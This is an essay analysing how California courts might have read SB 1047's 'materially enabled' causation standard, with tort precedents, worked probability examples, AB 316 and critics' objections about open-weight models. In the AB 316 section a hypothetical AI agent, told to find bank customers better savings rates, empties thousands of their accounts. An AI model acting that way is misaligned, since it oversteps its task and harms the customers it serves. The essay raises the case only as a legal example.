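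Calvin's explanation in August revived some of the reasoning that the privacy committee had rejected. In June, the committee's staff saw it as a defect that a robot's maker might escape the bill because he could "just as easily" have used a knife. Calvin used nearly the same words to describe a reason for excusing a developer.

The two positions are compatible, however, because they rest on different comparisons. The spring test concerned how hard it would be to produce the harm by any other means. The August exclusion concerned whether the particular developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model contributed to the harm. The stabbing robot would not have existed if its developer had not created the model that controlled it, so the exclusion does not protect that developer, though it does protect one whose model an attacker happened to use but barely needed.

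Calvin also called the change to the public-information exclusion a clarification. The June draft had excluded harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The August text required the information to be "reasonably" accessible to "an ordinary person", so on Calvin's reading, access by specialists was no longer enough. This narrowed the exclusion and so widened the standard. It is the clearest example of an August amendment that worked against developers, in a package that mostly answered their concerns.

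By 22 August, a further addition limited the exclusion to public information that people could get "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative". This too widened the standard, and it looks like a response to the committee's worry about information that began with another advanced AI, though it addresses only part of that worry. If someone asked a rival's covered model for a dangerous procedure and posted the reply on an ordinary website, a developer could still argue that the information was public, because the website is not a covered model. A court might have treated the rival's model as the source, but the wording does not require that.

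### From assurance to care

Lawmakers changed the causal wording, and they also twice changed how sure a developer had to be. Before 5 June, a developer seeking the limited duty exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The 5 June draft instead required "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close to one. It added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

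When the privacy committee removed the exemption, it kept the new phrase and used it for the safety protocol, which had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The August amendments then replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin said this was because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. He also pointed out that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law.

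The difference in wording matters most when the available tests are unreliable. Suppose a developer runs every known test for biological weapons capability and hires outside experts, and neither effort turns up anything alarming, but the whole field agrees that the tests miss a great deal. The developer could hardly have *excluded the possibility* of a dangerous capability. Whether it could have given *reasonable assurance* is debatable, because assurance is a claim about the model, and the evidence about the model is poor. It could well have taken *reasonable care*, which depends on its own conduct. Each change in wording therefore made compliance easier for a diligent developer.

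The August amendments also added the list of factors for judging a developer's care. Another amendment let developers choose specific tests before release, whereas the June draft had required them to identify sufficient tests before training. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative, so developers might not be able to specify the tests in advance.

The shift from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" reduced the effort the bill demanded of developers, but it did not change how much a model had to contribute to a harm. It also did not affect the release ban, which had never contained the words "reasonable assurance" and does not contain "reasonable care" in the final version. The ban prohibited even the most careful developer from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. A court would probably have considered the developer's precautions when judging whether the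 risk was unreasonable, but the ban depended on the risk that remained after them.

### Penalties only after harm or imminent risk

According to the June summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General could seek injunctions, damages for injured people and orders to shut down or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The summary attached no such condition to civil penalties. A company that failed to submit its safety protocol could apparently have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, even if the omission endangered nobody.

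The August amendments limited penalties to violations that caused harm or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The final text also bases the penalty on the cost of the computing power used for training, which is less than the whole non-labor cost of development. These were substantial concessions to developers.

The final text took away most of the state's power to fine a company for a dangerous-looking lapse, but the state could still go to court to stop one. The standard for injunctions became slightly looser, with no requirement of harm or imminent risk. Calvin described this change as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. The bill also stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies, but the Attorney General could still seek "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could presumably have ordered a shutdown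 in an extreme case.

Anthropic had pressed for a larger change. In a July letter to Wiener, it offered to support the bill if he amended it. Its main request was to shift the bill from enforcement before any harm towards holding companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, and it wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers. These requests concerned when the state could act and how a court would judge a developer more than how much a model had to contribute to a disaster.

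Wiener adopted the requests about the protocol and the Frontier Model Division. He adopted the enforcement request only in part, since an imminent threat was still enough for a penalty and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic told Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits now likely outweighed its harms to the industry, but that the company remained wary of overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting duties.

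## What would "materially enabled" have meant in a California court?

A California judge interpreting "materially enabled" would have started with the words and the drafting history, then looked at how California courts treat people whose carelessness helps someone else commit a crime. These sources make some readings unlikely, but they leave doubt about what a court should have compared the attack with.

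Suppose terrorists used a covered model in an attack that killed hundreds of people. There are at least four plausible tests for whether the model materially enabled the deaths:

- *Any real use:* the terrorists used the model for the attack and it helped them in some way.
- *Substantial factor:* a reasonable person would consider that the model contributed to the deaths, and its contribution was more than remote or trivial.
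- *But-for cause:* the deaths would not have happened without the model.
- *Significant advantage:* the model made the attack much easier, or much more likely to succeed, than the other tools the terrorists could have used.

All four give the same answer if the model designed a weapon that the terrorists could never have designed themselves, but they can differ if the model gave real help that the terrorists could have gotten another way.

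### The words and their history

The best support for the any-use reading is section 7 of the bill, under which courts were to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A lawyer for the state could have argued that the purpose was to prevent catastrophes, so doubtful cases should count. But the California Legislature gave the state two aims in its findings, to avoid the most severe risks of AI and to keep innovation open to academic researchers and startups, and a reading that serves both need not be broad.

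The any-use reading also makes "materially" redundant. Lawmakers added the word in August to a draft that had only "enabled", and courts avoid treating a deliberate addition as meaningless. A court would almost certainly have required more than some use of the model.

The word "enabled" favors a but-for test. To enable something is to make it possible, and a model hardly made an attack possible if the attackers would have carried it out anyway. But a but-for test doesn't allow for the degrees that "materially" implies, since the attack either would or would not have happened without the model. "Materially" fits better with a test of whether the model was a substantial factor in the attack or gave the attackers a significant advantage.

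Courts also presume that each part of a phrase adds something, so "materially enable" should cover harms that "cause" might not. The phrase may have lowered the amount of help required. More likely, the drafters wanted to block the argument that a terrorist who used a model was the only one who "caused" the deaths, and that the model only supplied the means. In that case, "enable" covers harm that a person commits with the model's help, and "materially" sets how much help is enough.

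The drafting history is the main obstacle to the significant-advantage reading. The spring drafts covered only harms that would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model, and the privacy committee removed that test in June. Courts are reluctant to read language back into a statute after legislators have removed it.

Still, the deletion is weaker evidence than it looks. The committee's main example, the stabbing robot, did not involve a human attacker choosing between tools. Lawmakers also added "materially" two months later, and a court could have concluded that the new word required some comparison with the alternatives, though not the exact comparison in the old test.

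### Substantial factor and but-for cause

In an ordinary California negligence case, jurors decide causation using a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). It defines a substantial factor as above and adds that the factor need not be the only cause of the harm.

The threshold for a "substantial" factor is low in California. In *Bockrath* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is a substantial factor, and that only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" contribution is not. The same court had warned in *Rutherford* (1997) against letting defendants who are clearly but-for causes avoid liability by calling their part insubstantial. If a court had applied these cases to SB 1047, a developer could not have avoided liability by showing that its model contributed only 5 percent to an attack that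 would have failed without that contribution.

The terrorists' far greater guilt would not have excused the developer either. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm is responsible for it even if another person's conduct was also a substantial factor.

The instruction's real limit is its optional last sentence, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Leaving that sentence out is sometimes a legal error. In *Soule v. GM Corp.* (1994), the carmaker had evidence that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles even without the alleged defect, and the trial judge wrongly refused to instruct the jury on that point.

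In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of a 12-year-old boy's drowning. Chief Justice Lucas's opinion replaced the old proximate-cause instruction with the substantial-factor one, partly because the old wording led jurors to look for the cause nearest to the death. The change matters for AI misuse because jurors who looked for the nearest cause of a terrorist attack would consider only the terrorist, and not the developer of the AI used in the attack.

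The but-for sentence does not apply when independent causes operate at the same time and each would have been enough alone. Suppose attackers ask two covered models for a plan and each supplies all of it. Neither model is a but-for cause, since the other would have been enough, yet both can be substantial factors. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2017), a court of appeal applied the same exception to larger groups of causes, where some combinations would have been enough. The exception would then cover a case in which attackers consulted five models and needed help from any three.

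A model that the attackers never used is not a cause operating at the same time. A developer could therefore have argued that its own model made no difference, because the attackers would have used a rival's instead. If courts accepted this argument, every developer of a comparable model could make it, and none would be responsible.

The bill gives courts a reason to reject the excuse that a rival's covered model could have provided the same help. The public-information exclusion does not count such a model as an alternative source, and it would be strange to bar the excuse there but allow it under "materially enabled". A developer could reply that lawmakers wrote this limit into only one exclusion and must have left it out elsewhere on purpose. I think the state has the better argument, but a court could have gone either way.

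A court might also have faced a case where nobody could tell which of several models gave the decisive help, perhaps because the attackers had deleted their records. California courts relax the usual proof of causation in asbestos cases, where doctors cannot tell whose fibers caused a cancer, and jurors get a separate instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*. Courts might not have done the same for AI. SB 1047 would have reduced the need for it by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make harms traceable to their models.

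### When someone else commits the crime

In negligence law, a *superseding cause* is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts once counted almost any intentional crime as a superseding cause. In *Kane v. Hartford Accident and Indemnity Co.* (1979), a California court of appeal said that this rule had lost its "dogmatic rigidity".

The modern test depends on foreseeability. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that it neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of crime. *Landeros v. Flood* (1976) goes further and rules out the crime as an excuse if the danger of such a crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

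That rule fits SB 1047 well. The bill required developers to guard against misuse, so a developer that had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons could hardly call a biological attack unforeseeable. The rule also partly answers CCIA's concern about the later acts of third parties, because California law already held people responsible for some later crimes by others if they should have foreseen them.

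Developers would still have had arguments. *Kane* required a "particular and foreseeable hazard", so a general awareness that criminals exist would not have been enough. In *Koepke v. Loo* (1993), another court of appeal wrote that criminal conduct will ordinarily supersede earlier negligence. If attackers had combined a model with other tools in a way no expert had anticipated, a developer might have persuaded a jury that it could not have foreseen this type of crime.

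It can also matter whether the criminal exploited a situation the defendant created. In *Collins v. Navistar, Inc.* (2013), someone threw concrete at a truck and killed a person inside. The court of appeal held that the instruction on criminal acts did not suit a claim about the windshield's design, because the attacker had not thrown the concrete because of the defect. The instruction would apply more naturally to someone who tricks a model into helping with an attack, since that person exploits a situation the model's developer created.

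It is unclear whether foreseeability would have limited the definition of critical harm, since the phrase "materially enabled" does not mention it. A developer would have done better to argue that the harm was unforeseeable as part of its case that it had taken reasonable care.

Even a foreseeable crime can be too loosely connected to a defendant's failure for liability. In *State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015), a parolee raped and murdered a 15-year-old girl four days after his release. Her sister sued the state's mental health department for failing to evaluate him before release as the law required. The California Supreme Court held that this failure was not the proximate cause of the death.

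The missing step was a second evaluator. To find causation, according to Bond Case Briefs' *State Dept. of State Hospitals v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the court would have had to assume a series of discretionary findings, all contradicting the first evaluator and ending in the man's commitment. The decision would have helped SB 1047 developers most when the state sought penalties, which required that the violation itself cause harm. If a developer had skipped its annual audit, for example, the state might have needed to show that an auditor would have found the weakness and that the developer would have accepted the finding and withdrawn the model in time.

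### Did the phrase only restate tort law?

According to Calvin, the August wording left ordinary tort law in place. He gave the example of an attacker who alters a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

He is right about the result in that example, because the developer's work was not a but-for cause. But the standard instructions use the term "substantial factor", not "materially enabled". Leo Gao wrote in *my takes on sb 1047* that materially contributing was less well established than reasonable care. California courts tend to give an advocate's explanation less weight than a committee's analysis, so Calvin's account would have been useful but far from decisive.

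Another summary sympathetic to the bill, the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, predicted that judges would often look for a but-for cause. It then explained the test both as whether the attacker *could* have caused the harm anyway and as whether the attacker *would* have done so. Tort law is concerned with the second question. If an impulsive attacker used a model but would never have bothered to read an equally good manual he had access to, the model is a but-for cause of his attack, even though it gave him no great advantage over the alternatives.

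SB 1047's definition of critical harm also departed from tort law by applying to careful and careless releases alike. In a negligence case, the jury compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. The Judicial Council of California explains that "conduct" in its jury instruction means the culpable acts or omissions behind the claim.

Suppose a developer carelessly omits a safeguard, and attackers then kill people with a weapon they could not have made without the model. The attackers would have defeated the safeguard within an hour. In a negligence case, omitting the safeguard did not cause the deaths, because a careful release would have led to the same attack. Under SB 1047, the deaths could still be a critical harm, because the attack would not have happened without the model. The penalty clause would have reduced this difference, since it applied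 to harm that a violation caused.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) made the related argument that tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care and that the bill largely clarified what this meant. That argument addresses how careful a developer must be, but not how much a model must contribute to a disaster.

Calvin's claim is therefore mostly right about the amount of help required, but the phrase did more than restate tort law. A court would probably have used the substantial-factor test, with its but-for limit, and applied it to the model as the definition required.

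### A $600 million attack

Suppose attackers follow a covered model's precise instructions for a cyberattack on a power grid and cause $600 million of damage. Suppose also that none of the exclusions applies and that such attacks succeed 25 percent of the time with the model's help. The question is how often they would have succeeded without it.

Out of 100 such attempts with the model, 25 succeed. If 20 would have succeeded anyway, the model accounts for 5 of the 25 successes, or 20 percent. If only 2 would have succeeded anyway, it accounts for 23 of the 25, or 92 percent. With *p* as the chance of success with the model and *q* as the chance without it, the model's share of the successes is:

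(*p* − *q*) / *p*

This calculation assumes that the model never makes an attack less likely to succeed. If bad advice ruined some attacks that would otherwise have worked, the model made more than 5 of the 25 successes possible, and its share would be above 20 percent. The assumption could therefore change the answer when the baseline is 20 percent, but not when it is 2 percent, because the model's share is then at least 92 percent.

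In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not. If these figures are the only evidence, the model's share must exceed one half, which means the model must more than double the chance of success. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court applied California tort law this way to Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the plaintiffs had to show that taking the drug had more than doubled the likelihood of birth defects. The power-grid attack would meet this test only if the chance of success without the model were below 12.5 percent.

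| Reading | 20% chance without the model | 2% chance without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any real use | Met | Met |
| Substantial factor | Not met if the but-for limit applies | Met |
| But-for cause | Not met, since the model accounts for 20% of successes | Met, since it accounts for 92% |
| Significant advantage | Probably not met, with success 1.25 times as likely | Met, with success 12.5 times as likely |

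The advantage and but-for readings can also lead to different results. If the model raised the chance of success from 40 to 70 percent, many people would call that a significant advantage. But the model would account for only 43 percent of the successes, which is too few to prove but-for causation from the figures alone.

A real case would have more evidence than these averages. The attackers' conversations with the model might show that it solved in an afternoon a problem they had been stuck on for months, which could prove causation even if the average share was only 20 percent. If they already had a working plan and asked the model only to check it, the case would be weaker, even with an average share of 92 percent. The averages would have to come from experiments that compare people working with and without a model.

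Most of the bill's duties applied before any attack, when nobody needed to decide which successes were due to the model. At a 20 percent baseline, the model adds five percentage points to the chance of a $600 million loss, or $30 million of expected damage per attempt. At a 2 percent baseline, it adds $138 million. A regulator who expected many attempts could reasonably worry about even the $30 million figure. Courts use the more-likely-than-not rule to decide past cases, and a court applying the release ban might not have used it to dismiss a future risk.

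SB 1047's text also does not settle how to count the damage when a model makes an attack worse. Suppose an attack would have done $450 million of damage without the model, and the model's help raised the total to $600 million. A court could treat the $600 million loss as a single harm, which would not have reached the threshold without the model, or it could count only the extra $150 million. The *Soule* decision supports counting only the extra, because it dealt with a defect's responsibility for the driver's *enhanced* injuries.

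### Three harder cases

Suppose a group uses a covered model to translate letters to a foreign supplier, arrange travel and keep accounts while planning a chemical attack that kills hundreds of people. Under the any-use reading, the model materially enabled the attack, because it did help the group. The public-information exclusion does not obviously apply, since translations of the group's private letters were not available anywhere else.

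The outcome depends on "materially". Ordinary translation software would have done the same job, so the group would have carried out the same attack without the model. The model's help therefore would not satisfy the but-for reading, the advantage reading, or the substantial-factor reading with its usual limit. A court would very probably have found no critical harm. The result could change if the supplier's letters used a technical dialect that no other available tool or person could translate, but then the help would no longer be routine.

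Suppose a covered model gathers findings from many obscure but public papers, works out how they fit together, and guides untrained people through a biological attack. On Calvin's reading, the public-information exclusion does not apply.

The state would still have to show that the model materially enabled the attack. If the group had no training and had failed for a year without the model, the standard is met under all four readings. If the group included an experienced virologist who would have reached the same result a few weeks later, the standard is probably not met under the but-for reading, though it is open to argument whether the later attack would have been the "same harm." A group without a virologist might have hired one, but the court would have needed evidence that someone with the right skills would have agreed. The possibility that such a person existed should not be enough.

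In the last case, an attacker downloads a covered model and alters it so heavily that the original gives no advantage. The altered copy then causes a catastrophe. The developer-conduct exclusion should exclude this harm even if the copy counts as a derivative. The any-use reading conflicts with the exclusion's purpose here, which is further evidence against that reading.

This case may be very rare. The original model cost more than $100 million to train, and an attacker who starts from it will normally save a great deal of time and money. Without it, the attacker would seldom build a model from scratch and would more likely use another company's downloadable model. The exclusion's reach therefore depends on the unsettled question of whether a developer may point to its rivals' models. If it may, the exclusion would protect most developers of downloadable models whenever a good substitute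 was available, but otherwise it would protect very few.

### AB 316 and the autonomous-AI defense

The cases so far involve human attackers. When an AI system acts without instructions, its developer might instead argue that the AI itself caused the harm. California has since limited that argument in AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Maggy Krell. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the final version 78–0 in September 2025 and the bill became law on 13 October. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

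AB 316 applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not assert as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no computing threshold and does not require a catastrophe, so it can apply to a small company's chatbot as well as to the largest models.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cited a dispute between Air Canada and a passenger. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with such a defense, so the bill was mainly a precaution.

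TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would bar evidence about an AI system even when it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The Senate then added a clause that protects such evidence. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still raise other affirmative defenses, including "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may show that other people were partly at fault.

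AB 316 therefore does not change the test for causation. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the plaintiff must still prove that the AI system caused the harm, and that the law does not create strict liability (liability without fault). AB 316 also does not help to choose between the four readings of "materially enabled", because the phrase does not appear in the clauses on the new defense.

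AB 316 mainly affects the law of superseding causes. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* quotes a definition under which a superseding cause may be the act of another person or some "other force". Without AB 316, a developer might have argued that its own system was such a force. The developer can no longer argue this merely because the system acted by itself.

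Unpredictability is a harder problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of AB 316 that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, which makes rules based on foreseeability and blame difficult to apply. Suppose an AI agent told to find a bank's customers better savings rates empties thousands of their accounts. Its developer cannot argue that the agent was responsible because it acted alone. But the developer can still offer evidence that no reasonable company could have foreseen the thefts, and may win if the jury accepts it.

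## Did the standard reach almost any downstream use?

Every draft of SB 1047 was aimed at catastrophes, so it is not literally true that the bill would have made developers answer for practically anything people did with their models, although critics often said so. Some of the arguments behind that claim are much better than the claim itself, and the one about open-weight models is largely right.

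The bill relied on its "hazardous capability" test until 20 June 2024. It then covered harms that a model "caused or enabled", and the word "materially" was added only in August. Many of the best-known objections were made before that change, and some critics kept repeating them after the text they described had been removed.

### General-purpose tools

In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (29 May 2024) cited the attack to argue against the hazardous-capability draft. The think tank argued that prosecuting Microsoft for the attack, or making it certify that no PC would ever help a criminal, would have been absurd, and that general AI models are the same kind of product. In its example, a model that describes the surroundings to a blind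 person could also help a killer drone find its target, and no developer can remove the second use while keeping the first.

The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar point in April about an earlier draft. It wanted users who intended harm to be liable, arguing that developers could not foresee "any and all conceivable uses" of a model. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated page from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes the bill's hazardous-capability text and concludes that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome of anyone using any app built on their model.

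Supporters' simplest reply was that the bill covered only enormous harms. The Foundation for American Innovation had already argued that $500 million is a less demanding threshold than it sounds, because estimates of MafiaBoy's damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, depending on whether they include the websites' lost business. That point about the threshold is fair, but under the final text an attacker like MafiaBoy who used a covered model would probably still fall outside the cyberattack item. It is doubtful that shopping sites count as critical infrastructure, and an ordinary person could have found instructions for so simple an attack elsewhere.

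The argument that the standard applied only to very large harms is weaker for penalties, because the penalty clause had no $500 million threshold. A careful developer still had little to fear from ordinary misuse, because the bill's duties concerned catastrophes.

Anthropic (2024) gave a better answer to the PC comparison in its 23 July letter on the "caused or enabled" text. It agreed that courts would be right not to blame a laptop maker for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the maker cannot realistically prevent the misuse. But developers can train an AI model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

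This works well when the request itself is suspicious, since a model, unlike a laptop, can detect that someone wants help spreading a pathogen, but it works badly when the request looks innocent. Chamber of Progress quotes an example by Dean Ball, in which a skilled hacker with poor English asks a model to write a professional email in the name of a water plant's IT director, then uses it to steal passwords. The hacker wrote all the malicious code himself. Neither the model nor its developer could easily have known what the email was for, and Ball compared blaming them to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

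Ball's example is good, but he used it against the wrong draft. Any fluent writer could have written the email, so the attack would not have met that draft's hazardous-capability test. His objection fits the 20 June text much better than the spring drafts or the final text.

The amendments do less to rule out the drone example. Suppose terrorists build drones around a covered model's vision system and kill hundreds of people. The public-information exclusion does not apply, because the model supplied a skill rather than information. If a small, cheap vision model would have worked just as well, the covered model probably did not materially enable the deaths. If only the covered model was good enough, the deaths could be a critical harm even though the capability was ordinary.

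That would still not make the developer liable. The bill would have required reasonable care, and a reasonable company may weigh the value of machine vision to millions of people against a small risk of misuse. The definition of critical harm could cover some general capabilities that no developer could sensibly remove, but the standard of care would have protected developers in those cases.

Much of the criticism about foresight overlooked what the bill required and whom it covered. Fei-Fei Li objected after the June amendments that coders and entrepreneurs would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Researchers at Caltech wrote in a letter that a similar burden was "virtually impossible". Brookings replied in September that, when the letter appeared, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from certainty. Most of the entrepreneurs Li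 described would not have counted as developers under the bill.

CalChamber's argument was stronger in April, before lawmakers relaxed the demanding test for an exemption. Even then, the developer had to consider only a few kinds of catastrophe, not every use.

### Should the user alone be responsible?

Some critics objected to any developer liability for a crime that someone else commits, however large the crime or the model's contribution. On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) wrote to Senator Wiener that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so the state should penalize bad conduct and not regulate the technology. A coalition letter of 27 August, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), made a similar argument against the amended bill. The signatories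 acknowledged that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith, but said that no amendment could fix its basic flaw, which was that it regulated how companies develop models.

No causal wording could have satisfied these critics. Their position is coherent, but criminal law is a poor substitute for precautions when the attacker expects to die, lives abroad or could never pay for the damage. In those cases the developer may be the only party the law can influence before the attack. Under California negligence law, moreover, one wrongdoer's guilt does not always excuse another's carelessness.

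Wiener relied heavily on that existing law. In an interview with Lawfare while the bill was pending, he said SB 1047 did not create a significant new risk of liability, since people could already sue model developers. a16z disputed this. It argued that most software reaches its users under a contract, and that in California a contract often bars a negligence claim for purely financial losses. It also pointed out that the bill would add requirements for safety protocols and audits, and would let the Attorney General seek large penalties.

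The argument about contracts is weak for the harms that mattered most. The victims of a biological attack have no contract with the developer, and death is not a purely financial loss. The argument is stronger for a cyberattack whose victims lose only money. The bill did add duties and a new enforcer, as a16z said. Wiener's reply therefore answers the charge that SB 1047 created a new responsibility for other people's misuse, but not the charge that it made that responsibility more burdensome.

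Jess Miers, a law professor who had worked for Chamber of Progress, raised a different legal objection in Techdirt when the bill was on the governor's desk. Miers argued that the bill contradicted long-standing principles that protect online platforms from liability for third parties. The comparison is doubtful, because a model produces its own text instead of hosting what users write.

### Models that developers cannot take back

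Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and anyone with modest skills can fine-tune a copy. The developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies, block a dangerous user or recall the model if somebody finds a flaw. Critics objected that SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible for changes it could not detect or prevent.

Critics made this complaint against every version of the bill:

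- In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected that few if any models would qualify for the spring drafts' exemption.
- On 19 June, with the Senate-passed text still in force, Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, told readers of a16z's website that the bill made developers legally liable for "the downstream use or modification of their models".
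- On 7 August, in a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that it would hold the original developer liable when another party misused its technology. She predicted that companies would respond by no longer releasing open models.
- A day later Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open-source AI, told Wiener that the bill needed substantial improvement if it was not to harm the open-source community.

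The objection continued after the August amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote on 19 August that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill would still push developers of highly capable systems towards closed development. On 4 September, after the bill had passed, MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* reported that open-source developers and their backers still feared liability for uses they could not control.

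Part of the dispute concerned the shutdown duty rather than causation. Critics feared that a developer would have to be able to switch off every downloaded copy. The privacy committee had said in June that developers needed this ability only for models they controlled, and that the open-source community could "rest easy". a16z replied in August that the text applied this limit to derivatives but not to "a covered model". Brookings later accepted that the wording could have caused confusion, and the final amendments applied the limit to both. Downloaded copies were then safe from remote shutdown, but this change did not affect the developer's responsibility for what people did with them.

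Fine-tuning was the harder problem. Brookings noted that the 16 May draft let one company alter another's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. Wiener promised to fix this, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The final text made a company responsible for its own version once its fine-tuning passed the cost and computing thresholds. Calvin presented the permanent $10 million threshold as further protection for open source, since a company that spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations.

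The $10 million threshold protected people who modify models, but left the original developer responsible for every cheaper modification. Cheap modifications are the main danger. Brookings reported that a committed person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

Miers nonetheless overstated the burden. She wrote that the original developer would be liable for "all subsequent changes", but under the bill, responsibility transferred after heavy fine-tuning. Her examples of derivative models were based on Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3. By her estimate, GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. She also described "hazardous capabilities" and a "positive safety determination", terms from the spring drafts.

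Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, which appeared after nine rounds of amendments, also has a weak main objection. It argues that a duty to put in place "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification is incompatible with open release. But the final clause, as Mowshowitz quotes it, required *reasonable* protections that were appropriate to the risks, and covered only derivatives "controlled by the developer", which excludes a copy on a stranger's computer.

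The article's criticism would have been stronger if aimed at the safeguards duty and the release ban, which both extended to what happened outside the developer's control. Before publishing weights, a developer had to consider what its model could do after someone removed the safeguards. If the altered model posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a mass-casualty attack, publication was unlawful. Brookings conceded this in substance, writing that the bill made open release more difficult to the extent that a jury would find it careless to release dangerous capabilities without restriction. It added that ordinary negligence law might well do the same.

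Supporters disagreed on how to answer. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, denied in *Setting the Record Straight*, its August reply to House Democrats, that the bill would slow open-source innovation. Yoshua Bengio was more candid about the trade-off. In his view, a law that never stopped an open release would be pointless. Kohler quotes him as arguing that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm, and that developers cannot deal with it by "putting 'illegal activity' outside the terms of service".

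Ball made a subtler objection in Hyperdimensional after the August amendments. He argued that open-source software had flourished partly because developers could disclaim liability broadly, and he called the bill "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy". Those disclaimers are terms between a developer and its users and don't stop third parties from suing, so the bill would have changed a custom more than a legal right. But open-source developers have relied on that custom for decades, and many of them give their work away.

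The open-weight objection is therefore correct about whom the final text held responsible, but it does not show that the bill banned open models. Developers could safely publish a model that remained harmless without its safeguards, which probably described most open models in 2024. Lofgren herself cited a federal report from July that advised monitoring open weights rather than restricting them at that time. The burden would have grown as models became more dangerous, and would have fallen much more heavily on open developers than on companies that keep their weights private.

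### Vague words and ambitious prosecutors

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, worried that developers would be judged in hindsight. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written while the bill was pending, he imagined a developer that releases a model with safeguards it sincerely believes are reasonable. A few years later, when opinions about AI have shifted, an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were unreasonable. Ng concluded that no developer could be sure what a future jury would accept.

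a16z's letter of 2 August made the more technical case. It called the bill "rife with ambiguities", and complained in particular about the definition of artificial intelligence and about "reasonable assurance", which the text explained only by saying that it did not mean certainty. It added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, especially if they carry criminal penalties.

The August amendments addressed much of this criticism. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that Brookings noted courts have applied for hundreds of years. They also removed the perjury clause, which weakened both the constitutional argument and Ng's talk of a "conviction". Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill's duties in court, so developers did not have to worry about county prosecutors enforcing them.

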